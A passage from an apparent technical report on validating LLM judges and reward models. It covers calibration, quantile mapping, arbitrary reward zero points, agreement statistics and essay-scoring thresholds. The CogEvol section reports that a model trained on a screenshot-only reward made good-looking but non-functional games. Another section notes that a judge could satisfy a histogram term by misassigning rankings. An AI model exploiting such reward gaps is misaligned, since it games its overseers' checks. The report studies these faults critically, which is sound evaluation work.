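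A low expected calibration error is weak evidence of accuracy on its own, because a grader that always reports the base rate gets a perfect score of zero. The result also depends on the choice of bins, and errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel. Thies and colleagues describe another problem that arises when there are many possible outcomes. When models predict how a person would rank 15 films, each of the more than one trillion possible rankings has a tiny probability, so the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies are also tiny. The error was therefore close to zero almost regardless of how well calibrated the models were.

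### Why a calibrated grader's scores vary less than human labels

The comparison of score distributions treats a difference in spread as a fault. For a grader that is calibrated but imperfect, a difference in spread is a mathematical necessity. The proof takes four steps:

1. In a calibrated grader, items with a score of 4 have an average label of 4. If an evaluator multiplies score by label for each of these items, the average product is 4 × 4 = 16, the square of the score. The same holds for every other score.
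2. Over all items, the average of score times label therefore equals the average squared score. The average label also equals the average score.
3. The covariance of scores and labels is the average of score times label, minus the average score times the average label. By step 2, this equals the average squared score minus the square of the average score, which is the variance of the scores.
4. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. With the grader's variance in place of the covariance, one of the grader's standard deviations cancels, and ρ equals the grader's standard deviation divided by the human one.

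If σ is the standard deviation of the human labels, this gives:

standard deviation of a calibrated grader's scores = ρσ

A calibrated grader whose correlation with human scores (ρ) is 0.6 has 60% of the human spread. A calibrated grader can have the full human spread only if ρ is 1 and it makes no errors, so any grader that matches the human spread and makes errors is miscalibrated. With equal spreads the calibration slope is ρ, so high scores are too high on average and low scores are too low.

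The error formula from the previous section shows what this costs. With equal means and a grader spread of ρσ, the mean squared error is:

ρ²σ² + σ² − 2ρ(ρσ)σ = σ²(1 − ρ²)

Suppose a developer now stretches the scores away from their mean until their spread is σ. The order of the scores and the correlation stay the same, but the error becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ). The increase is σ²(1 − ρ)², which is positive for every correlation below 1.

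| Correlation ρ | Spread of calibrated scores | Error when calibrated | Error after stretching to the human spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3σ | 0.91σ² | 1.40σ² |
| 0.6 | 0.6σ | 0.64σ² | 0.80σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.9σ | 0.19σ² | 0.20σ² |

Stretching harms weak graders most. It hardly matters at a correlation of 0.9, but at 0.3 it turns a grader slightly better than always giving the average into one considerably worse.

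If human marks on an exam have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, a calibrated grader whose marks have a correlation of 0.6 with them will give marks with a standard deviation of 9. An essay that the grader gives 78 is two standard deviations above the mean, so stretching the grader's marks to match the human standard deviation raises it to 90, even though the average human mark for such essays is still 78.

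Someone might still want the stretched marks to report what share of essays earn top marks. If the marks roughly follow a normal distribution, people give 90 or more to about 2.3% of essays, while the calibrated grader gives 90 or more to only about 0.04%. A school that reported the share from the calibrated scores would badly understate it. Stretching corrects the share, but if scores and labels are jointly normal, people would give 90 or more to only about a quarter of the essays that the stretched grader marks that high.

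The conflict also affects grader A. Replacing its 2s with 2.5 and its 3s with 2.75 makes it calibrated on the ten answers and lowers its mean squared error from 0.2 to 0.125. It also lowers the variance of its scores from 1.2 to 1.075, and the histogram no longer matches the human one. An evaluator who required a match would reject the better version. (With only ten answers, these replacements might not help on new ones.)

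Among calibrated graders, the one whose scores vary most is the most accurate, because mean squared error equals the variance of the human labels minus the variance of the scores. For a calibrated grader, the variance of the scores is also the resolution term of the Brier score. Both are 0.072 for the recalibrated grader that reports 20%, 50% and 80%. This fits the advice of Gneiting and colleagues to establish calibration first and then prefer sharper forecasts.

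A grader with a narrow spread isn't necessarily calibrated. Moving grader C's scores halfway toward 3 gives them half the human spread, but their order is still reversed. Grader D also has half the human spread, but because its correlation is 1, it would need the full human spread to be calibrated.

If a grader has the right mean and a spread of exactly ρσ, that establishes only weak calibration. Suppose a grader gives scores of 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and the average labels at those scores are 2.2, 2.6 and 4.2. The scores and labels both average 3, and the best-fitting line for predicting labels from scores has a slope of 1, so the grader's spread is ρσ. Yet none of the three scores equals the average label of the items that received it. Finding such errors and estimating ρ both require human labels for the same items.

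### Measurements on reward models

Scores from reward models trained on preferences have no natural zero, so researchers have to turn them into something people can check, and they have done this in several ways.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, includes an early check of reward model calibration. Three annotators rated answers on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers plotted the average reward at each human rating, separately for helpfulness and safety. The average reward rose with the rating, and they concluded that the reward models were well calibrated with human preferences.

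Meta's plot groups answers by human rating and averages the reward, whereas a calibration check groups them by reward and averages the human rating. The two methods can give different results. Grader D would produce a perfectly straight rising line in a plot like Meta's.

Meta's plot also has shaded bands extending one standard deviation above and below each average, which show more about single answers than the line does. If the rewards at one rating are roughly normal, about a third of them fall outside the band. The bands of neighbouring ratings overlap, so an answer with a lower human rating can easily get the higher reward. For comparison, if scores and ratings are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, the average score rises in a straight line with the rating, but the grader still puts about 30% of randomly chosen pairs in the wrong order.

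More recent work mostly measures calibration on pairs of answers, comparing the preference probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula with how often people prefer each answer. *RewardUQ* (2026) does this with expected calibration error and counts each pair twice, once in each order. The average predicted and actual preferences are then both exactly 50%, so every reward model is calibrated in the large on such data. *WildReward* (2026) also starts from score differences, but converts them into probabilities using two fitted numbers, a method called Platt scaling. When its evaluators kept only pairs with large score differences, they found that the size of the difference reliably indicated how confident the reward model should be.

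A reward model could be perfectly calibrated on pairs of answers to the same prompt even if its scores for different prompts are not comparable. Adding 5 to the scores of all answers to one prompt changes none of the differences between those scores, so it leaves this calibration unchanged.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibrated reward" in yet another sense. An answer's calibrated reward is the share of a model's other answers to the same prompt that the reward model scores lower. The calculation uses no human labels, so a reward model with a completely reversed ranking would have calibrated rewards too.

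Thies and colleagues measured calibration on RewardBench 2, a test in which a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They took the Bradley–Terry reward models on the test's public leaderboard and converted each model's four scores for a prompt into probabilities that add up to 100%. They pooled the probabilities across all prompts and answer positions, sorted them into ten equal bins, and compared the probabilities in each bin with how often those answers were correct. They left out the test's "ties" category, where several answers can be correct.

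Reward models with a low calibration error also tended to rank high on the leaderboard. The relationship was strongest for safety and for noticing off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence follows correctness less closely in mathematics because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong.

This relationship holds for existing reward models, but the measure does not guarantee it. A model that gave all four answers the same score would assign each a probability of 25%. Because exactly a quarter of the answers are correct, its calibration error would be zero even though its choices would be random.

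*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a case where a model's calibration improved but its ranking accuracy fell on the RewardBench benchmark. The researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters to give each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, and measured calibration after grouping the ratings into bad, normal and good. The expected calibration error on RewardBench was 0.27 for the original language model, 0.11 after training on preferences, and 0.05 when the training also included labels for absolute quality. But adding those labels reduced the share of RewardBench comparisons that the model got right from 91.3% to 88.9%, although the share rose slightly on two of the three other benchmarks.

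#### Calibration while a model trains

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) provide the most detailed measurements in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They work at FuturixAI, which built the judge they tested. The judge is given a mathematics problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and outputs the probability that the solution's final answer is correct. They fitted its Platt scaling on 1,024 labeled solutions from four other language models and then left it unchanged.

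The first run used the judge's probability as the reward for training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each of the run's 25,600 solutions was checked against an answer key to test whether the judge stays calibrated on answers from a model that is changing in response to its scores. A second run used a comparison judge with the same underlying language model, prompt and fitting procedure, but this judge took its probabilities directly from the language model's prediction of the next word.

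| Measure | FuturixAI judge | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Area under ROC curve | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average probability minus actual accuracy, over the run | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

The calibration error was about half as large, while discrimination differed only slightly. The last row explains much of the difference in calibration. Expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between the average probability and the actual accuracy, so at least 0.09 of the comparison judge's 0.141 comes from its probabilities being too low on average. Comparing averages would have revealed a good part of the problem in this case.

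It is less clear that the better calibration produced a better model. After training, the small model solved 76.8% of the problems in a standard test with the FuturixAI judge and 75.5% with the comparison judge. With only one run of each, that difference is within the noise. One likely reason for the small difference is that the training method subtracts the average reward of the eight solutions to each problem, so scoring all eight too low by the same amount has no effect.

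The FuturixAI judge was less well calibrated on hard problems. In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only the 1,758 problems that the small model mostly failed. The judge gave solutions an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct. On the full set of problems, its probabilities had been slightly too low. It still separated correct from incorrect solutions well on the hard problems, with an area under the curve of 0.89.

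On a fixed set of answers to programming tasks, the judge's probabilities were also too high. Before Platt scaling, only 74% of the answers it rated more than 90% likely to be correct were correct, compared with 87% in mathematics. The scaling fitted on mathematics left an expected calibration error of 0.142 on programming, and a new fit on 100 programming answers reduced this to 0.090. Correcting calibration on one subgroup can also worsen it on another. For the comparison judge, the scaling fitted on mathematics raised the calibration error on instruction-following tasks from 0.199 to 0.300.

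Agnihotri and Kapoor also fitted both judges on 100 labeled answers from a mixture of mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. The expected calibration errors were then almost identical, at 0.058 for the FuturixAI judge and 0.059 for the comparison judge. But the FuturixAI judge was much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an area under the curve of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the other judge. Someone who looked only at calibration error would have missed this difference.

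They also tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, on the same mixture. Its raw scores, converted directly into probabilities, implied a 90% chance of being correct where the true rate was 47%, and the calibration error was 0.455. Fitting on 100 labels cut the error to 0.073, but the area under the curve was only 0.71. On two benchmarks of preference comparisons, which resemble its training data, Skywork-Reward-V2 did have better Brier scores than the FuturixAI judge.

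## Score distributions that match by construction

Agnihotri and Kapoor needed labeled answers to correct their judges' probabilities. But a developer needs only a list of human scores, with no record of which items they belong to, to give a grader the same score histogram as people.

### Quantile mapping

Quantile mapping replaces a grader's scores with human scores of the same rank. With equally many scores on both sides, it has three steps:

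1. Sort the grader's scores from lowest to highest.
2. Sort the human scores from lowest to highest.
3. Replace the lowest grader score with the lowest human score, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.

Here it is applied to the ten answers from earlier, once with scores from an invented reward model and once with random numbers from 0 to 99.

| Answer | Human label | Reward model's score | After mapping | Random number | After mapping |
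|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3.1 | 1 | 62 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.9 | 3 | 17 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −1.4 | 2 | 88 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 45 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | −1.2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 71 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 93 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.1 | 4 | 29 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 2.8 | 5 | 54 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.3 | 4 | 38 | 3 |

Both mapped columns have exactly the same histogram as the human labels. The mapped reward model scores match the human labels on six answers and are one point off on the other four, with a correlation of 0.83. The mapped random numbers match on two answers, with a correlation of −0.08. Mapping can create ties but never reverses the order of two answers, so the random numbers still rank the answers randomly.

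For new items, developers work with percentiles. If 70% of the grader's earlier scores were at or below the new score, the new item gets the human score at the 70th percentile. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, write this as:

new score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(grader's score))

F_J gives the share of grader scores at or below a value, F_H does the same for human scores, and the −1 means reading F_H backwards, from a share to a score. The items used to fit the map had both kinds of score, but neither function depends on which grader score is paired with which human score, so shuffling the human labels among those items would produce the same map.

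One study tested 17 ways of correcting LLM judges on five datasets with five-point scales, holding out 30% of the items. A version of quantile mapping came first overall. It cut the average absolute error by 31%, to 0.53 points, and raised the share of exact matches from about 42% to 55%. So matching the distribution can help if a judge is too strict or bunches its scores, because it removes the part of the error caused by differences in mean and spread.

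The rest of the error depends on the correlation, and a map of this kind cannot reorder the items. Across all methods, the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. If the Pearson correlation was similar, exactly matched scores would have about the same squared error as giving every item the human mean, because stretching a weak grader's scores adds error.

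The results also show that a better histogram and better individual scores need not go together. The method that estimates raters' error rates had the most exact matches, 57%, but reduced the distance between the distributions by only 4%. Even quantile mapping reduced the distance by only 28%. One reason is that all items the grader scored 4, for example, must get the same replacement score, so a grader that gives whole-number scores usually cannot reproduce the human histogram.

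Other projects build the mapping into their graders. *ActTraitBench* (2026) uses it to convert LLM judges' scores to human norms for a personality questionnaire. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) first fits a regression on labeled texts and then maps the result onto the distribution of human scores. The regression can learn which texts are better, but the mapping would produce a matching histogram even if the regression had learned nothing.

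### Why new items don't expose a manufactured match

Developers normally avoid fooling themselves by testing on items they did not use for fitting, but this hardly helps with a distribution match. If a grader outputs random numbers, its scores on new items have the same distribution as its scores on the old ones, so after mapping they will fit the human histogram on the new items too, provided that the distribution of human scores hasn't changed much.

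In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) adjusted LLM judges' scores for how successful a conversation was. They used 32 conversations between strangers to match the mean and standard deviation of the judges' scores to those of human scores. They then applied the same correction, without refitting it, to 200 conversations in which people booked or changed flights with an AI voice system or a human agent. The average distance between the judges' score distributions for overall success fell from 1.44 to 0.29.

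The judges now shared a scale, but most were still bad at picking the better of two conversations. On the question of which agent had handled the task better, the best of nine judge set-ups agreed with the majority of human raters 64.7% of the time, and the worst 38.4%. Always choosing the shorter conversation agreed with the majority 65.0% of the time, and individual raters agreed with the other raters 84.2% of the time.

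A more extreme example comes from climate science, where researchers routinely adjust simulated rainfall so that its average matches observations, then check the adjusted average on later years. Maraun and Widmann (2018), in *Cross-validation of bias-corrected climate simulations is misleading*, deliberately adjusted simulated summer rainfall from around Maputo, in Mozambique, to match observed rainfall in the taiga on the border of Norway and Finland. This adjustment, fitted on 1956–1980, passed when tested on 1981–2005, while a sensible adjustment for the Norwegian town of Bodø failed.

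The algebra explains both results. After the adjustment, the error in the average depends only on whether the simulated and observed averages changed by the same amount between the two periods. In Mozambique and the taiga, they happened to do so. Similarly, if a developer shifts a grader's mean to match the human mean, comparing the two means on new items tests only whether they changed by the same amount.

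Maraun and Widmann recommend evaluating aspects of the simulation that the adjustment did not fit, such as patterns over time. They can't compare individual days, because a free-running climate model doesn't reproduce the weather of particular dates. Evaluators of graders can compare individual items, since they can get a human label for the same item.

With such labels, a quick test is to shuffle the grader's scores among the items and recompute the statistics offered as evidence. The shuffle does not change matching means, spreads and histograms, but a correlation that reflects real agreement falls to around zero. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a paper on LLMs that stand in for survey respondents, recommends this kind of comparison for similarity measures and gives 500 as the number of shuffles typically needed.

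### Essay-scoring engines

In essay scoring, the automated and human averages sometimes match because the automated scores have been rescaled. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, call giving the automated scores the same mean and standard deviation as the human scores "a popular scaling method". Their employer, the US testing organization ETS, includes this step in RSMTool, its software for building and evaluating scoring engines. RSMTool converts each raw score to a number of standard deviations above or below the engine's mean on the training essays, then converts that number back to a score using the human mean and standard deviation on the same essays.

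Not every engine's scores are rescaled. RSMTool produces six versions of each score, three of them rescaled, and has a setting for engines whose developers have already done the rescaling. But an engine fitted by minimizing squared error gives scores with a narrower spread than the human ones, so if a study reports equal spreads, rescaling is a likely reason.

People usually rescale scores this way to improve agreement, not to deceive. For a given engine, this rescaling maximizes quadratic weighted kappa, a common agreement measure that penalizes large misses more heavily. The gain can be tiny. On a writing task scored from 0 to 2 and taken by 11,532 students, rescaling raised kappa from 0.896 to 0.900 and left the correlation unchanged, as it always does.

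Casabianca and colleagues also added random noise to the engine's scores for this task. With the most noise, the correlation with the students' true scores (the average that many human raters would give) fell from 0.99 to 0.68, and kappa fell to 0.57. The average score fell only slightly, from 1.44 to 1.41.

One widely used rule for approving scoring engines requires the automated mean to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human mean. An engine rescaled to the human mean will almost always pass on essays like those it was trained on. But the same rules also require a kappa or correlation of at least 0.70, and rescaling cannot raise the correlation.

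### The arbitrary zero of a reward model

Scores from reward models trained on preferences have no natural zero because of the loss that training minimizes. For one comparison, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it as:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

Here r is the reward, and σ turns the difference in rewards into a probability by the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose the preferred answer gets 2.0 and the other gets 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the probability is 82% and the loss is 0.20. With rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 the loss is still 0.20, so training does not favor either pair of numbers.

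Because people compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant added to its scores, and the preferences don't determine that constant. In practice, it depends on things like the network's starting weights and what it has learned to share between prompts.

This makes the overall spread nearly as arbitrary as the mean. The total variance of the rewards is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' averages, and the loss does not constrain the second part. Suppose the rewards for each prompt have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the human scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5. Adding a random constant to each prompt's rewards, drawn from a distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.12, makes the overall mean and standard deviation match those of the human scores without changing the model's preferences.

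Only the differences between rewards within a prompt have a fixed size, and they measure degree of preference rather than points on a human scale. Halving all the rewards would change the loss.

The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, so researchers and developers choose it. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to add up to zero, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists subtracting a running mean among its remedies for reward models. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on training programming agents, groups attempts at the same task that had the same outcome, then subtracts each group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, because the scores aren't on a shared scale across tasks. Every group of two or more then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of almost 1, however good or bad the attempts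 were.

### Training a judge to match a histogram

A developer can also reward the match during training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge trained this way at the Indian company Gnani.AI. The judge rates the helpfulness of two answers in English or an Indian language and ranks one against the other. Most of its training reward depends on the individual pair, with 4 points for choosing the correct side and penalties for ratings far from the labels. Another term adjusts the reward according to how evenly the rankings are balanced over a batch.

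This term cut the total variation distance between the judge's histogram of rankings and the target histogram from 0.327 to 0.083. The share of verdicts that would have to change to make the histograms equal fell from about a third to about a twelfth. Raj and colleagues write that this happened "without lowering accuracy", and they report no rise in accuracy from it. They note that calibration continued to improve during training but accuracy did not.

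That is expected of a term that depends on a batch's counts, because a judge can satisfy it by giving the missing rankings to the wrong pairs. The term may still help keep a judge from relying on a few rankings. Better evidence that this judge is accurate is its score of 90.8 on RM-Bench, which tests choosing the better answer. A model with nine times as many parameters scored 87.3.

The target histogram also came from a model, Google's Gemini Flash, which had labeled the preferences in the Indian languages. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the judge against human preferences in those languages.

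### CogEvol's revised judge prompts

*CogEvol* (2026) describes a better use of score distributions. The CogEvol team trains models to make slides and interactive web pages for lessons. Two prompted judges score screenshots of each web page on six qualities, and their scores make up much of the training reward.

With the original prompts, the judges gave the top mark for scientific correctness to 91% of 500 pages from a 27-billion-parameter model, and the average score was 4.88 out of 5. Training depends on differences between scores, and rescaling could not have separated the roughly 455 pages tied at 5. The team revised the prompts to include descriptions of what each score means, and evaluated the revisions by the score distributions they produced. On the same pages, the average fell to 3.54 and the share of top marks fell to 3%.

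Subtracting a point from every score would also have lowered the scores, without improving the ranking of the pages. The team therefore obtained human ratings for 128 pages. The Spearman correlation with these ratings, which compares rankings, rose from 0.672 to 0.741 for the two judges alone and from 0.711 to 0.749 for the full reward, which also includes automatic checks of the page. The new prompts had brought the order of the pages closer to the human one, and the histograms could not have shown this change.

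The averages still did not match, at 0.54 for the full reward and 0.25 for the human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who required equal averages would have rejected the version that ranked the pages best. A developer could close this gap by rescaling, without changing the ranking.

The 128 pages are limited evidence because they came from only eight prompts, with eight pages per prompt from each of two models, a small weak one and a large strong one. A judge could get a fair correlation by recognizing the stronger model's pages, even if it couldn't correctly rank the pages one model wrote for the same prompt. The team also used this measure of agreement to choose among candidate prompts, and if it did so on these pages, part of the improvement may be luck.

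The judges also saw only screenshots, so a good-looking game that didn't respond to the player could score well, and this fault didn't show up in their histograms. After one model was trained on a screenshot-based reward, its games scored 18.8 out of 100 under a new reward that included operating the controls, about 36 points lower than before the training. Under the old reward, the drop was only 9.7 points.

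### Faults that show in the scores alone

A histogram of the grader's scores is enough to show saturation like CogEvol's, even without human scores. It also shows which scale points go unused. Under the revised prompts, no page got a 5 for layout, readability or aesthetics, so the judges were in effect using their five-point visual scales as four-point scales. That may be right if none of the pages deserved a 5, but it is a reason to test whether the judges give excellent pages a 5.

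The histogram should include a bar for missing scores. When Raj and colleagues limited the length of their judge's output, its result on another benchmark fell from 88.3 to 83.7 because some responses ended before the verdict. Subasic and colleagues could not process a small judge's output up to 20% of the time. Dropping such cases without reporting them can bias an average, particularly if most of them come from long or difficult answers.

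Drift is a change in how a grader scores over time, for example after a company updates the model behind it. Developers can look for it by rescoring a fixed set of items at intervals. Since the items are the same, a clear change in the histogram must come from the grader. CogEvol's new prompts lowered the average scientific correctness score by 1.3 points on identical pages, and the team rescored its earlier models whenever it changed the reward.

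An unchanged histogram doesn't rule out drift, because the grader may have raised some items' scores and lowered others. Comparing each item's old and new scores reveals this, also without human labels.

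## Measures of per-item agreement and disagreement among human raters

Several measures summarize how well a grader agrees with people who scored the same items. They differ in how they treat matches that occur by chance, near misses, and a grader that uses the scale differently from people.

### Six measures of agreement

- Percent agreement is the share of items to which the grader and a person gave the same score.
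- Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between score and label, ignoring its direction.
- Cohen's kappa is percent agreement corrected for chance. If P is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected from unrelated scores with the same marginal distributions, kappa is (P − E) / (1 − E). A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce.
- Quadratic weighted kappa also corrects for chance, but it weights each miss by its squared size. A miss by two points counts four times as much as a miss by one.
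- Lin's concordance coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, is meant for continuous scales. It measures how close the pairs of score and label come to being equal.
- The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items, as opposed to differences between raters and random error. It has several versions. The absolute-agreement version counts it as an error if one rater is stricter than another, and the consistency version does not.

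Here are the results for the ten answers from earlier. The intraclass correlation is the absolute-agreement version.

| Grader | Percent agreement | Mean absolute error | Kappa | Weighted kappa and concordance | Intraclass correlation | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| B | 0% | 1.4 | −0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 40% | 1.6 | 0.19 | −1 | −1.25 | −1 |
| D | 10% | 1.0 | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1 |
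| Always 3 | 40% | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Ordinary kappa is positive for grader C, which reverses the human order, because kappa treats a miss by four points like a miss by one. It is a poor choice for a five-point scale. (The intraclass correlation can go below −1 because of a small-sample correction.)

Grader D ranks the answers perfectly but scores most of them too high, and only the correlation does not reflect this. The correlation is also unaffected by a constant shift. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 15 points and a grader gives every student 15 points too few, the correlation and the consistency version of the intraclass correlation are both 1, but the concordance coefficient is 0.67 and the percent agreement is zero. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation for this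 reason.

### What weighted kappa measures after a match

Weighted kappa is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the mean squared error expected by chance. If scores and labels are unrelated, the expected error is s² + S² + (m − M)², where m and s are the grader's mean and standard deviation and M and S are the human ones. Putting in the error formula from earlier gives:

weighted kappa = 2ρsS / (s² + S² + (m − M)²)

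Lin's coefficient has the same formula. For two raters, the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation differs from it only by a correction that shrinks as the number of items grows.

Any difference in means makes the denominator larger, and a difference in spreads also pulls the result toward zero. If the means match and both spreads equal σ, the formula becomes 2ρσ² / 2σ², which is ρ. So once the distributions match, weighted kappa and concordance both equal the correlation. Matching removes the penalty for a shifted or squeezed scale, but the correlation can still be anything from perfect to reversed.

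The formula also explains why rescaling an essay-scoring engine's scores to the human mean and spread maximizes weighted kappa. A calibrated grader with a correlation of 0.6 has a weighted kappa of 0.53. Stretching its scores to the human spread raises that to 0.60, but also raises the mean squared error, as shown earlier. Developers will therefore choose different scales for the same engine depending on whether they maximize weighted kappa or minimize squared error.

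All the coefficients except percent agreement and mean absolute error depend heavily on how much the items differ. If a grader's scores have the same mean and spread as the labels and a mean squared error of 0.4, their correlation with the labels is 0.8 when the labels have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.44 when the standard deviation is 0.6. Evaluators can therefore raise a coefficient by including more very good and very bad items. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations between human and judge ratings from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, and warns that the sampling deliberately widened the range of scores.

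### Two graders with the same pass rate

Suppose people pass 90 of 100 answers, and graders E and F each pass 90 as well.

| | Both pass | Only the grader passes | Only people pass | Both fail | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader E | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
| Grader F | 88 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 96% | 0.78 |

At this pass rate, unrelated verdicts would agree on 82% of answers by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 = −0.11 for grader E and (0.96 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.78 for grader F. Grader E catches none of the ten bad answers, and grader F catches eight.

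Kappa's own weakness is that it depends on the pass rate. If people and grader F had each passed 50 answers and F had made the same four mistakes, agreement would still be 96% but kappa would be 0.92. It is therefore worth reporting both agreement and kappa, as *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) does for a judge that labels harmful behaviour in chatbot responses. The judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement, so the judge did much better than guessing.

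### Thresholds in educational testing

Educational testing has the most settled rules for using both kinds of evidence. Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed them in 2012 for essay-scoring engines, and testing organizations still use them widely. Casabianca and colleagues give the thresholds as follows:

- Weighted kappa or the correlation between the engine's scores and human scores should be at least 0.70. The square of 0.70 is about a half, so the engine then accounts for roughly half of the variance in human scores.
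- Weighted kappa should be less than 0.10 below the value for two human raters.
- The standardized mean difference should be less than 0.15 in either direction. This is the difference between the engine's mean and the human mean, divided by a standard deviation.

The standardized mean difference depends only on the marginal distributions, and it is zero for graders A, B and C. Its threshold in the rules is meant to catch an engine that is too harsh or lenient overall, and the other two thresholds are meant to catch individual errors.

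Texas used these rules in spring 2024, when an engine made by Cambium Assessment scored 9.7 million short answers and essays from the state's reading and writing tests. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, people also scored about 28% of the responses, and their scores replaced the engine's. This group included a random tenth of all responses, some responses with unusual features, and those the engine had scored with low confidence. For short answers, the state also required the engine's rate of exact agreement with a person to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two people.

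Every item passed on the random sample. The low-confidence sample is a better test of what the standardized mean difference can detect, since the state sent those responses to people because the engine was likely to be wrong. The table compares three short-answer items, the first scored from 0 to 2 and the others scored 0 or 1.

| Item | Sample | Human mean | Engine mean | Standardized mean difference | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa | Weighted kappa, two people |
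|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4, reading | Random | 1.02 | 1.03 | −0.02 | 72.4% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Grade 4, reading | Low confidence | 1.07 | 1.08 | −0.02 | 56.7% | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Grade 6, rewriting sentences | Random | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 94.5% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Grade 6, rewriting sentences | Low confidence | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.02 | 80.8% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Grade 9, rewriting sentences | Random | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.94 |
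| Grade 9, rewriting sentences | Low confidence | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 95.1% | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The standardized mean difference is almost zero in all six rows, while weighted kappa ranges from 0.51 to 0.96. For the grade 4 item, exact agreement was 16 points lower on the low-confidence responses, but the standardized mean difference was the same. A grade 10 reading item badly failed the mean test on its low-confidence responses, with a standardized mean difference of 0.37, yet its exact agreement (59.6%) and weighted kappa (0.56) were both slightly better than the grade 4 item's.

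The grade 4 item would have passed the state's three short-answer tests even on the doubtful responses. Two human raters gave the same score on only 61.7% of them, so the engine's 56.7% was just within the limit. A rule that compares the engine with people is more lenient on responses that people find hard to score.

Casabianca and colleagues criticize relying on kappa because noise in the human ratings limits kappa. They prefer the proportional reduction in mean squared error, which works like the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency but compares the engine's scores with students' true scores (the average of many raters' scores) instead of single human ratings. Estimating it requires two or more human ratings for some responses.

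The experiment described earlier, which added noise to an engine's scores for one writing question, also measured the effect on students' total scores. One noisy version had a weighted kappa of 0.74 and a mean score almost equal to the human mean. The correlation between two human raters was 0.82, so this version would have met all three thresholds. On a shortened test where the question was worth about 9% of the points, students' total scores differed from those under human scoring by about 14 points (root mean square), compared with 8 for the original engine. The standard deviation of total scores was around 70 points, so the effect of the noise was noticeable but not large.

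Casabianca and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.70 for their measure too. They add that at any value below about 0.95, the engine could reward things that human raters would not.

Their most striking example is less convincing. It is an item with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and a standardized mean difference of 0.01, but a proportional reduction of only 0.25. The formulas don't allow these values on a single set of responses, because a kappa of 0.86 with nearly equal means implies a reduction above 0.4. The figures may come from different sets of responses, since only some responses get a second human rating.

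### Two kinds of spread

This report has so far treated the human label as the correct answer. But people often disagree about how to grade an essay or a chatbot's reply, and one could object that such items have no correct label. If so, a grader could at most match a distribution of labels, and comparing distributions would be the right test.

The objection has force, but it concerns the spread of opinions about one item. The comparison in question uses the spread of scores over all items. Suppose ten people each judge 100 answers, and consider two extreme cases:

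- Every answer is contested. Five people pass it and five fail it.
- Every answer is clear. All ten people pass 50 of the answers, and all ten fail the other 50.

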